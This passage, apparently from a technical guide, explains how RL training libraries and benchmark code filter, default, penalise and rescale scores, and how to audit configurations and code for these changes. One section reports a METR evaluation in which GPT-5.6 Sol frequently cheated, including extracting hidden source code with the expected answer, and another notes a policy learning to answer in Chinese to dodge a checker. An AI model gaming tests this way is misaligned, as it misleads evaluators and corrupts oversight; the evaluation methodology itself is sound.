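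### The range in OpenRLHF

OpenRLHF's version of dynamic sampling requires the user to set a range of scores. The minimal launch command sets this range to 0.0 and 1.0, and according to the manual, "Samples outside the range are dropped". Read literally, this rule would drop nothing from a run whose verifier returns 0 or 1, since neither score lies outside the range.

A range filter's effect depends on whether it tests individual scores or group means, and on whether a value exactly at a bound counts as inside the range.

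| Value tested | Value at a bound | Effect when every score is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each sample | Kept | Drops nothing |
| Score of each sample | Dropped | Drops everything |
| Mean of each group | Kept | Drops nothing |
| Mean of each group | Dropped | Drops groups that are all right or all wrong |

The last row is the most likely reading, because the manual calls the feature "DAPO-style filtering" and only that row's combination does what DAPO does. The manual also requires more than one response per prompt for filtering, which would be unnecessary if the filter tested each sample separately. However, the manual doesn't confirm this reading. A reader can check it in the source code by finding the line that computes the tested value and the line that compares it with the bounds. In that comparison, `<` and `<=` give opposite results for a group whose responses are all correct.

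The distinction matters most when someone changes the scoring scale. *DAPO* gives a right answer 1 and a wrong one −1. Suppose a user copies this rule into OpenRLHF and leaves the filter range at 0.0 to 1.0. If the filter tests group means and excludes the bounds, it drops a group with four right answers out of eight, because the mean is 0. It keeps only groups with five, six or seven right answers. The policy would never train on a group with four or fewer right answers, and accuracy over the remaining samples could never fall below 62.5%.

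The filter can also drop groups that would have contributed to training, because it uses the "scores" field while the trainer computes advantages from "rewards". Suppose a custom function returns correctness as the score, and correctness plus a small formatting bonus as the reward. If all eight answers are right but only three have the correct format, the rewards differ and the advantages aren't zero, but the filter would drop the group because the scores are all 1.

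Unlike DAPO, which refills the batch, OpenRLHF may train on a smaller batch. The manual warns of this and recommends generating extra responses, which requires OpenRLHF's asynchronous mode. The minimal command uses 128 prompts with eight responses each, or 1,024 samples. If each response had a 90% chance of success, about 73 groups, or 583 samples, would pass the filter. An unexplained drop in the number of samples per step is therefore a useful sign that a filter is active.

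### Missing grades and changed denominators

When evaluation code drops a sample, it is usually because the sample has no grade, regardless of what its score would have been. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the grader marks 60 right, marks 20 wrong and fails to grade the other 20. The accuracy is 60% over all 100 questions or 75% over the 80 graded ones. The second figure can appear without anyone choosing it, because pandas, a Python library that many researchers use for tables of results, skips missing values by default when it averages a column.

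Some missing grades don't show up in a count of parsing errors. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that LLM judges sometimes returned empty replies in a valid format, which the parser accepts. The rate of ordinary parsing failures also varied sharply. One Qwen model was nearly perfect in most settings but often failed when it had to reason step by step in Greek.

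Failures often depend on the model under test, so dropping them can do more harm than dropping a few samples at random. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a simple pattern search failed to find the answer in a model's response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the search failed on 97.6% of responses from the EuroLLM model with 1.7 billion parameters and on almost none from the version with 9 billion. If the evaluation dropped these failures, the smaller model's score would be based on only about one question in forty.

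Counting parsing failures as wrong answers causes a different distortion. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models perform when prompts or answers are compressed, used this rule. On one benchmark, the parser found an answer in 49% of a small Gemma model's ordinary responses and in 88% of its compressed ones. If 70% of the answers it found were right in both cases, the recorded accuracy would rise from 34% to 62% with no change in the model's ability. The paper therefore withholds any accuracy gain where the parser found answers in fewer than 95% of the ordinary responses. That cutoff affected 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

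*SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, reports its extraction rates but dismisses the exclusions too quickly. The parser found usable answers in 4,690 of a Llama model's 5,000 responses to MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper excludes the other 310 and calls the effect on the judges' accuracy negligible. A judge with 80% accuracy on the 4,690 could have anywhere from 75% to 81% accuracy on all 5,000. The exclusions probably weren't random, since the paper attributes them to complex mathematical formatting.

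The reason for a failure matters as much as its frequency. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports how many usable verdicts each judge gave under each condition. Two Gemini judges were missing about 2% of their verdicts on three of the eight conditions because they hit the provider's rate limits and ran out of retries. Rate limits have little to do with answer quality, so these gaps are less worrying than gaps caused by difficult formatting.

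*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) is a good model of disclosure. It examines how irrelevant framing, such as a note about what other reviewers thought, changes the scores that LLM judges give answers on a 1–10 scale. For each of seven judges, it reports why the parser sometimes found no valid score and how often this happened, from 0.9% for GPT-4.1 to 2.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some judges wrote "high" instead of a number, gave a range such as "7–8", or reached the token limit before giving a score. Between 19% and 28% of the failures were whole numbers outside the scale, such as 0 or 11. The parser therefore contains a range filter, which drops an 11, whereas a cap would have recorded it as a 10.

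Xu and colleagues logged these failures and excluded them. They argue that this didn't bias their comparisons, because the failures were rare and the mix of causes was similar for plain and reframed answers. They also calculate that treating every cut-off reply as maximally biased would change their main results by less than 0.02 points. They didn't repeat the analysis with the failures filled in. A similar mix of causes doesn't prove that failures were equally common in both conditions, and the calculation covers only cut-off replies.

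Their figures allow a rougher check that covers every failure. Llama's mean score was about 5.7, so a missing score could be at most 4.7 points from the mean, and a 2.6% failure rate could shift the mean by at most 0.12 points. A note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the mean by 1.56 points, far more than missing scores could explain. Negative emotional wording lowered it by only 0.07 points, so missing scores could matter for that result.

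When failures are common, a study can report results both with and without them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict flipped after a rewrite. For one Gemini judge, 153 of 735 pairs of verdicts had an unreadable reply. Excluding these pairs gives a flip rate of 7.6%, while counting each as a flip gives 26.6%. The paper concludes that the true rate lies between the two, but this holds only for the items still in the comparison, because an earlier parsing failure had removed 55 of the 300 items.

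### Three time horizons for one model

The rule for scoring runs in which a model cheated can change a result by more than a factor of 20. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

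| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if the evaluator counts it as success and 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs.

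Discarding cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them, had it not cheated, as it did in the honest runs. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, that assumption overstates its ability. Discarding also leaves no data for a task if the model cheats in every run. METR lost all its data for several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work.

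The scoring rule also affects how the model ranks against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on detecting the cheating, since a successful run with undetected cheating counts as an honest success. METR relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

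## Fallback values and overrides

A fallback value is a preset score that the software records when grading fails, for example because the grader took too long or a parser couldn't read its reply. An override is a preset score or penalty that the software applies based on some property of the response, usually its length, regardless of the answer's quality.

The most common fallback is 0. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 also gives 0 to a wrong answer, so ungraded and wrong answers get the same score. If a model's recorded accuracy is 81%, a reader can't tell from the scores alone whether it answered 81% of the questions correctly with a grader that never failed, or 90% correctly with a grader that failed on a random tenth of the questions.

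The same fallback is easier to see with a reward model. In the earlier example, raw scores had a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, so a score near 0 would almost never occur naturally. If 2% of grading calls fail, the histogram gains a small, isolated spike at 0, the mean drops to 7.84 and the standard deviation rises to 2.27. But if the grader's scores already have a mean of zero, a fallback of 0 is an average score, so an ungraded response scores higher than about half of the graded ones.

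### Errors and timeouts in grading code

The sample judge function on Ding's manual page records unreadable replies as 0. It accepts only whole numbers, so replies ending in "8.5", "8/10" or an 8 between asterisks score 0. It doesn't check the range, so if a judge wrote 80 instead of 8, the score would be 80. The fallback covers only the parsing, which comes after the request to the judge. If the judge's server is down, the function raises an error and returns no score.

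Scoring calls that time out can also receive a fallback value. In verl, the simplest reward manager, the component that calls the scoring function, grades responses one at a time in the process that runs the training loop, so one slow call holds up the whole run. According to a comment in the source code, the likely causes are a slow symbolic comparison of two formulas or a long, degenerate response that makes a pattern search extremely slow. There is no time limit by default, but users can set one in seconds with `compute_score_timeout`. If a call exceeds the limit, the manager records a reward of 0.0, prints a line to the console and moves on.

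The code also does some things that the description of this setting omits. The limit works only in the program's main thread. In other threads, the code runs without it and gives no warning. The manager also catches timeout errors that the scoring function raises itself, for instance when its connection to a remote judge times out. Those responses get 0.0 even if the user never set a limit, and the program then prints that the call exceeded "Nones", because it adds an "s" for seconds to the empty setting.

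Timeouts also affect the logs. A scoring function can return extra values with each score, such as whether the answer was correct, and the manager collects these in lists. A response that times out adds nothing to the lists. With ten timeouts in a batch of 1,024, the list of correctness values would have 1,014 entries, while the batch would still have 1,024 rewards. Average correctness would therefore exclude the timeouts, while the average reward would count them as zeros.

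### The cost of one timeout

Suppose the policy writes eight correct answers to a question and one grading call times out. The recorded scores are seven 1s and one 0, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The group advantage is then (0 − 0.875) / 0.331, or −2.65, for the answer that timed out and 0.38 for each of the others. (Code that divides by G − 1 gives −2.47 and 0.35.) Without the timeout, all eight scores would be equal and the group would have no effect on training. Dynamic sampling removes groups whose scores are all equal, but it wouldn't remove this one because of the 0. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to write a correct answer, as strongly as if that answer had been wrong.

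The error reverses when wrong answers score below 0. *DAPO* gives them −1 instead of 0. If a custom scoring function in verl follows that rule, a timeout still scores 0.0, which is higher than the score for a wrong answer. In a group of seven wrong answers and one timeout, the timed-out response gets an advantage of +2.65.

If grading calls that time out receive a fallback score of 0, correct answers make up a larger share of the zeros as the policy improves during training. Suppose 1% of calls time out at random and wrong answers also score 0. When the policy answers half the questions correctly, only about 1% of the zeros belong to correct answers. At a success rate of 90%, the share is 8%, and at 99% it is half.

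Failures that affect a whole group do less harm to the advantages. If all eight calls time out, the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment by Plesner and colleagues that fits this reasoning. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual samples led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points, but when up to 15% of whole groups were reversed, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of a clean run. The experiment also marked wrong answers as right, which a fallback of 0 can't do, so its figures don't carry over directly to timeouts.

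### Penalties for long and cut-off responses

Length overrides change the reward in different ways, and the differences show up in both the histogram and the training signal. For example, OpenRLHF applies `--reward.stop_properly_penalty_coef` to responses that stop at the token limit. If the coefficient c is between 0 and 1, OpenRLHF multiplies the reward by c. If c is negative, it replaces the reward with c.

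| Raw score of a cut-off response | c = 0.5 | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −3 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A coefficient of 0.5 penalizes only positive scores. It leaves a 0 unchanged and raises a −1 to −0.5, so if wrong answers score −1, a wrong answer that runs out of tokens scores higher than one that finishes. The negative coefficient has a similar problem with reward models, because it raises a very poor score of −3 to −0.5. It also gives every cut-off response the same score, which creates a point mass, while multiplying by 0.5 keeps different scores distinct.

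TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, subtracts a fixed amount instead. Its manual page for PPO, *PPO Trainer*, describes the setting `missing_eos_penalty`, which lowers the score of any response that doesn't finish with the token that marks the end of a text. The setting is off by default, but both example commands on the page set it to 1.0, so a user who copies a command gets the penalty without having chosen it. At that value, every unfinished response loses one point, whether its score is positive or negative, and the differences between unfinished responses' scores stay the same.

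The TRL page also defines the logged metric `objective/scores` as the mean of the scores the reward model returned. This suggests that the metric excludes the penalty, but the page also describes the penalty as a deduction from the score, so a reader would have to check the code. TRL separately logs the number of end tokens, which gives a rough count of finished responses.

*DAPO* uses a penalty that increases with length. Let n be the number of tokens in a response, L the maximum length and C the size of a buffer before the maximum. The penalty is

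- 0 if n ≤ L − C
- ((L − C) − n) / C if L − C < n ≤ L
- −1 if n > L

The experiments in *DAPO* set L to 20,480 and C to 4,096. A response of up to 16,384 tokens has no penalty, one of 18,432 tokens loses half a point and one of 20,480 tokens loses a full point. The software subtracts the penalty from the score of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one.

On a chart of score against length, right answers form a flat line at 1 that bends at 16,384 tokens and falls to 0 at the limit. Wrong answers form a parallel line that starts at −1 and falls to −2. A histogram of the scores has spikes at 1 and −1, each with a tail to its left, and no scores between −1 and 0. It may also have a spike at −2, from responses that reached the limit without a correct answer. Someone who didn't know the formula might take the bend as evidence that the model reasons worse beyond 16,384 tokens.

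The penalty grows gradually with length, but even a small penalty can produce a large negative advantage. A response 41 tokens over the threshold loses only 0.01 points. If all eight responses in the group are correct and the other seven are short, its advantage is again −2.65, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even small differences. DAPO's own recipe avoids this case by dropping groups in which every answer is correct, but a recipe that copies the penalty without this filter does not.

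Other libraries define the threshold relative to their own limits. OpenRLHF subtracts the buffer from the maximum number of new tokens, which is 64,000 in its minimal command, so the same buffer of 4,096 would start the penalty at 59,904 tokens. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions*, a reference page for its training library, describes the penalty as applying to responses "exceeding max_response_length", whereas in DAPO's formula the penalty starts a full buffer earlier. The exact threshold is best computed from the code.

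The benefit of these penalties is less clear. DAPO's starting recipe gave cut-off responses a punitive score, which can punish sound reasoning for being long. Leaving those responses out of the training update instead raised the AIME 2024 result from 30% to 36%, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. Each gain comes from adding one technique to those before it, so a different order could give different gains. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which leaving out cut-off responses helped when the token limit was short but not when it was long.

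### Correct answers recorded as wrong

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Many occur when the parser can't find or read the answer and the score defaults to 0. The largest public correction of such errors took place on the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its benchmarks used 1,324 difficult maths problems and expected models to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Models that boxed their answer or introduced it in other words got no credit.

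In February 2025, Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models submitted to its leaderboard with Math-Verify, a more flexible checker. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that models gained credit for 61 more problems on average, or 4.66 percentage points. Qwen scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek scores almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in boxes. On the algebra subset the average gain was 8.27 points, and in extreme cases models gained nearly 90 points on a subset. The top 20 in maths changed almost completely. The top four overall stayed the same, but many models lower down rose by 200 places or more.

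Some of the errors occurred after the parser had found the answer. The old checker didn't accept 0.333333 for 1/3, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. A count of failed parses would miss these errors. Hugging Face wrote that Math-Verify had completely fixed all of these issues, but its table of examples shows the new checker parsing a boxed 41 as 4, which may be a typo.

Later evidence shows that Math-Verify's results also depend on its configuration. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted 79.9% of the rewrites it should handle, and a configuration for plain expressions accepted 53.8%. The two gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs, so "graded with Math-Verify" is an incomplete description of a method. Spaces and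 punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the default configuration's failures. Models produce these rewrites less often than the test did, so the figures don't measure the loss on a real benchmark.

Xin also separated rejections from crashes and timeouts. One checker gave a verdict on only 87.3% of the correct rewrites but accepted every one it judged. With a fallback of 0, it would appear to reject one correct answer in eight, and somebody might try to loosen its comparison rules when the fault was in its parser. The same fallback makes a checker look more accurate on wrong answers, because every crash looks like a correct rejection. Xin therefore reports "N/A" instead of 0 where a checker returned no verdicts.

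Gupta and Joshi collected false-negative rates from across the field. Rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct maths answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This last figure is a share of rejections rather than of correct answers, so it would rise with the model's accuracy even if the checker stayed the same.

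A simple formula estimates how much such errors weaken training. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, they multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Gupta and Joshi discuss a rule-based checker that had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on a set of maths problems, so J is 0.896 and the signal is about a tenth weaker. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning but can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

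Parsing failures depend on how the model writes, so they aren't random. Gupta and Joshi report that natural false negatives slowed early learning and lowered the final result to 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the errors were repaired. TinyV, a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rules rejected, made the repairs and added 6% to the time per training step. A policy can also adapt to the checker. In one experiment, the checker rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

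### An audit of multimodal graders

The studies so far mostly treat an unreadable answer as wrong, but some benchmarks substitute an answer the model never chose. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about images. Hasan and Lwowski collected responses from five open models that each fit on a single 16 GB graphics card: Pixtral-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Gemma-4-E4B and two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model generated the most likely next token at every step, with no random sampling. Hasan and Lwowski then scored the same stored responses with each benchmark's own parser, changing only the fallback for unreadable answers.

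The table shows how often the fallback applied across the five models and how many percentage points it added compared with counting unreadable answers as wrong.

| Benchmark | Fallback in the released code | Responses affected | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | Option with the closest spelling | 0–37% | 0–22.0 |
| OmniMedVQA | Option with the closest spelling | 1–39% | 0.5–8.3 |
| PMC-VQA | Option with the closest spelling | 0–61% | 0–9.7 |
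| MMMU | Random option | 4–27% | 0.7–8.7 |
| ScienceQA | Random option | 7–84% | 2.7–30.3 |
| POPE | Always "yes" | 0–5% | 0–2.5 |
| MathVista | Closest spelling, after a language model tries to extract the answer | 1–4% | 0.4–1.7 |
| MathVision | Counts as wrong | 54–69% | 0 |

The largest effect that Hasan and Lwowski attribute to the fallback alone was on MMAD, a test of spotting industrial defects. When asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." The letters of this sentence were slightly more similar to "Yes" than to "No", so the scoring code treated the reply as "Yes" and marked it correct. On the 1,670 questions, Pixtral scored 65.6% and Llama 74.1% under this rule, compared with 44.4% and 52.2% when unreadable answers were counted as wrong. The other three models always gave a readable letter, so their scores didn't change. A longer token limit reduced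 the gaps only to 18.3 and 17.1 points, so most of the unreadable answers hadn't just been cut off.

A random fallback adds more to the score when questions have fewer options. Pixtral's answers were unreadable on 29% of the MMAD questions. At that rate, random guesses would add about 7 points with four options and 15 with two. The closest-spelling rule added 21, because it favoured "Yes" and "Yes" was usually correct. Gemma had a similar rate of unreadable answers on MMMU, which has more options and a random fallback, but the fallback added only 4 points.

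Hasan and Lwowski had human readers label what the model had answered in 130 of the MMAD responses, without seeing the correct answers or the scores. The parser couldn't read 110 of these. The model had committed to an option in only 23% of those 110, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Counting them all as wrong was also inaccurate, since 17% gave the right answer in words, such as "No." The parser couldn't read a third of all responses, so scoring those as zero would remove five or six points of earned credit, while the closest-spelling rule added more than 20 points of unearned credit. For these two models on MMAD, a score of zero was clearly the smaller error.

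On ScienceQA, the parser accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Llama usually wrote the second form, so the code replaced 84% of its answers with random options. Its official score was 44.8%, of which 30.3 points came from lucky guesses. Accepting both forms and counting the remaining failures as wrong raised the score to 74.3%. Hasan and Lwowski leave ScienceQA out of their headline figure of 22 points because the failures came from one format mismatch and a different prompt would change the failure rate.

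PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, has a different fault. Its closest-spelling rule runs on every response, even those the parser has already read. The fallback alone added 2 points to Llama's score, but the rule also replaced answers that the parser had read correctly, which lowered the score by 21 points.

Hasan and Lwowski measure every fallback against counting unreadable answers as wrong. MathVision already counts them as wrong, so its result had to be zero, and they go too far in treating that zero as evidence that fallbacks distort scores and unreadable answers don't. MathVision still marks more than half of each model's responses wrong without extracting an answer from them. MathVista is better evidence for a remedy. Its closest-spelling rule would have added a spurious 10 points on the original responses but added only 0.9 after a language model had extracted the answers.

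A low failure rate doesn't guarantee a reliable score either. The reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had no unreadable answers on MMAD, but it repeated the options while it reasoned. Eleven of MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts take the last option letter in a response and scored the model at 78.4%, while the other two take the first and scored it at 68.9%.

The audit covers only small open models, and stronger models that follow instructions closely would be less affected by the fallback. Changing the fallback alone didn't reliably change which model ranked first. The fallback matters more to someone deciding whether a model is good enough to use, since 44% and 66% accuracy on a yes-or-no task could lead to opposite decisions.

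### Choosing a fallback

In the earlier example, the grader failed on 20 of 100 questions. Accuracy was 60% with those failures counted as wrong and 75% with them left out. Replacing each failure with a random guess among four options would give 65% on average.

Scoring an unreadable answer as zero keeps a model from gaining by giving one. Zero is also fair when format is part of the task, because a program that needs a single letter can't use a paragraph. But it unfairly penalizes the model when the grader is at fault, and the leaderboard shows how large that penalty can be on a benchmark meant to measure mathematical ability.

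A random guess treats a model that didn't answer like one that didn't know, so neither falls below chance, but it adds noise. In the example, the 20 guesses have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so grading the same answers twice can give different results. In training, guessing has no benefit over a fallback of 0 to offset this noise. If grading fails at a rate f regardless of correctness, a fallback of 0 gives ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = f, while a guess among k options gives ρ⁺ = f/k and ρ⁻ = f − f/k. J is 1 − f in both cases, so guessing restores none of the lost signal.

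Recording the score as missing is the most accurate option. In training, the software could compute the mean and standard deviation from only the graded responses and give the ungraded one an advantage of zero. The group of eight correct answers would then have no effect, as it should. The code has to handle missing values explicitly, because a single "not a number" value in an ordinary average would make the average and all eight advantages invalid.

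Leaving failures out rewards unreadable answers, which is the main objection to doing it. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong. If 30 of the wrong answers had been unreadable and left out, its score would rise from 60% to 86% with no more correct answers. A model that rambles when it doesn't know would outrank an equally able model that guesses, and a policy in training could learn to trigger the exclusion. Leaving failures out is safe only when they are unrelated to the response.

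Retrying suits temporary faults such as rate limits and lost connections. A code grader from ByteDance allows up to four retries of a call to its service. Retrying can also help with an LLM judge that samples its replies, because the next reply may be readable. It doesn't help with a slow pattern search, which will be just as slow the second time. A fallback is still needed for when every retry fails. Hasan and Lwowski found that VLMEvalKit, a toolkit behind another public leaderboard, retries the extraction and, if that fails, picks an option at random.

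Stopping the run keeps false scores out of the data and makes the fault obvious. This is reasonable for a short evaluation. Stopping a training run on hundreds of processors because one judge wrote "8/10" would be excessive, but stopping it when failures exceed, say, 1% of a batch would catch a broken grader before it did much harm.

The best choice therefore depends on why grading failed. A response that ignored a clear format should get a 0, while a fault in the grader should lead to a retry and, if that fails too, a missing value. Timeouts are harder to classify because the slow calls that verl's limit guards against can come from gibberish, which deserves a 0, or from a correct answer in a complicated form. Regrading a sample of the timed-out responses with a much longer limit would show how many were correct.

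## Finding transformations by reading configuration and code

Most score transformations leave a trace in a run's settings or code, so a reader can find them without running anything. The reading has six steps:

1. Pin the library version.
2. Export the resolved configuration, which is the full set of settings the run used, including defaults nobody typed.
3. Compare the export with the defaults of that version.
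4. Search the code for bounds, error handlers, default values and the treatment of missing scores.
5. Trace the score from the grader to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) or to the results table.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 inside custom functions and remote scoring services.

### Version, resolved configuration and defaults

The library version is the first thing to check because two releases can treat the same settings differently. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, the reference page for its command-line flags, describes a fault that version 0.10.2 fixed. When users chose the Muon optimizer, earlier releases also applied Muon's high learning rate to parts of the model that a second optimizer handles. This wrecked the pretrained embeddings that represent each token within about 100 steps. The fault affected learning rates, not scores, but a change to a clip's default would be just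 as hard to see in a list of settings.

For an installed package, recording the version number is usually enough. For code from a repository, the record should include the commit and any local edits. A reward server or an LLM judge needs its own entry because it can change independently of the trainer.

The simplest way to get the resolved configuration is to make the program print its settings as soon as it has read them. In a library driven by command-line flags, this takes one added line of code. verl stores its settings using the OmegaConf library, which can write them out as text. Printing the settings again from the same version, with only the required ones filled in, gives the defaults. Lines that differ between the two printouts are settings somebody chose, but the matching lines also need checking because some defaults change scores.

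An exported configuration can miss defaults that the code supplies only when it needs them. *Source code for verl.trainer.ppo.reward* (Barroyer, 2025) shows how one version of verl loads its reward function. If the user has set up a sandbox (an isolated environment for running the policy's programs) but no memory limit, the code sets a limit of 1,024 megabytes, which need not appear in the configuration. A correct program that needs more memory could fail its tests and get a 0.

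Anyone checking a published benchmark can also compare the paper with the released code. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues did this for eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), checking nine settings in each, including the prompt, the token limit, the extraction rule and the denominator. The documentation matched the code on 28 of the 72 settings, contradicted it on 8, and didn't specify the other 36.

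One of the contradictions was a missing constant. AthenaBench asks models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and turns the average error, E, into a percentage:

100 × max(0, 1 − E / 7.7)

The divisor, 7.7, appears in a configuration file but not in the paper. With this divisor, an average error of 1 point gives a score of 87.0. A reader who assumed a divisor of 10, the top of the severity scale, would calculate 90.0. The formula also floors the score at 0, so any average error above 7.7 scores 0.

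CTI-Bench's documentation describes exact-match scoring for a task in which models name the group behind an attack, but its released code can also give credit for related groups. Llama-3.3 named the right group in 22 of 50 cases (44%), but scored 70% under the looser rule.

### Searching the code

Useful search terms for bounds in Python are `clip`, `clamp`, `min(`, `max(`, `tanh` and `sigmoid`. Most hits, such as the PPO ratio clip, will be unrelated to scores. Filters are harder to find because a filter can be a single comparison, so it helps to search for `mask`, `filter` and every line that compares a score with a number.

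Error handlers start with `try` and `except`. In Barroyer's code, the trainer calls the reward function for the rewards plus extra values, such as whether each answer was correct. If anything goes wrong, it prints the error, calls the function again for the rewards alone and leaves the extra values empty. If the second call succeeds, training continues, and the logged correctness curve has a gap but the reward curve does not. The software has also graded the batch twice. If the grader is a judge that samples its replies, the second set of scores may differ from the first.

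Berriche and colleagues found an error handler that sent error messages to be scored. SecEval, a set of multiple-choice security questions, allows five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code stored the error messages as the model's answers, and the parser found stray letters from A to D in them. Recorded accuracy was 0.3% and rose to 81.4% when Berriche and colleagues raised the limit to 16 tokens.

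Default values appear in function definitions and in calls such as `.get("name", value)`, which returns `value` if `"name"` is absent. Searching for `nan`, `None`, `dropna`, `fillna` and `nanmean` can find code that handles missing scores. The divisor of every average also needs checking. In another CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The released code divides by the number of readable answers and so reports 100%, whereas dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

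### Tracing the score

A search finds lines of code but doesn't show whether a run reaches them, or in what order. To find out, the reader starts at the line where the grader returns the score and follows the score through every function that uses it, listing each operation. If the score branches, for instance into one copy for training and another for the dashboard, each branch needs its own list.

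Variable names don't reliably show what a score represents. In the code that Ding gives for scoring with a conventional reward model, verl reads the score from a field called `probs`, which suggests a probability between 0 and 1. But the request to the model sets `activation` to false, which presumably turns off the squashing function that would produce a probability, so the score would have no upper limit. Both the field and the setting are hard-coded, so an exported configuration would contain neither.

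Some settings turn on a transformation that their names don't indicate. In verl, changing the reward manager from the default, `naive`, to `dapo` adds a penalty for overlong responses. When a response consists of several outputs, as can happen when a model works in stages, the standard managers send only the last one to the grader.

The reader continues the trace into any file or server that the configuration points to. This requires the version of any custom function file used during the run, which may differ from the current one, and the launch command and code for any server. If another company runs the scoring service, the reader can trace the configuration only as far as the service's address and can find out what the service does to scores only by testing it.

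### The transformations in one launch command

OpenRLHF's minimal launch command trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. The table lists the steps that could change a score, assuming the reward function returns 0 or 1. The filter's range suggests that it does.

| Step | Source | Effect on scores of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, grading and any fallback in `math_reward_func.py` | Command, but only as a file path | Unknown until somebody reads the file |
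| Range filter from 0.0 to 1.0 | Command | Probably drops groups that are all right or all wrong |
| Subtraction of the group mean | Command, through `reinforce_baseline` | With two right answers in eight, 1 becomes 0.75 and 0 becomes −0.25 |
| Clip from −10 to 10 | Default | None |
| Division by the standard deviation of the advantages | Default, as far as the manual shows | Rescales the advantages |
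| Discounting of later rewards | Default factor of 1.0 | None |
| Penalty for cut-off responses | Absent from the command, and the manual gives no default | Depends on the default |
| Penalty for overlong responses | Absent from the command | Probably none |
| Running normalization | Off unless the user types the flag | None |

The command therefore names two transformations directly, the filter and the subtraction of the mean, and a file that may contain more. The clip is on by default, and the division probably is too. The manual doesn't say explicitly that the division is on, but it lists a flag that disables it.

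The command also turns off a default transformation in OpenRLHF, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts away from the original model. The flag `--algo.kl.use_loss` moves this penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss. Deleting the flag to simplify the command would change the reward.

A default of 0 doesn't always leave the score unchanged. The penalty for cut-off responses, for example, can be a multiplier, in which case 0 would erase the reward and 1 would preserve it. In this run, the difference would affect only responses that gave a correct answer and then kept writing until they reached the 64,000-token limit. To determine what the default does, a reader has to find the line that defines the flag and the line that uses it.

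The penalty for overlong responses could cause a false alarm. It is inactive because it needs a buffer length, which the command doesn't set. But its strength defaults to 1.0, so an export would make it look active.

### When the server and the trainer both normalize

The launch command for OpenRLHF's example reward server includes `--reward.normalize_enable`, which makes the server normalize its scores. The trainer accepts a flag with the same name, and if a user sets it in both commands, the scores are normalized twice. A reader who finds the flag in one command still has to check the other.

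Suppose the raw scores start with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, and the server always subtracts 8 and divides by 2. After some training, the raw mean has risen to 12, so the server's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the trainer then standardizes them with their current mean and standard deviation, a raw score x becomes

((x − 8) / 2 − 2) / 1 = (x − 12) / 2

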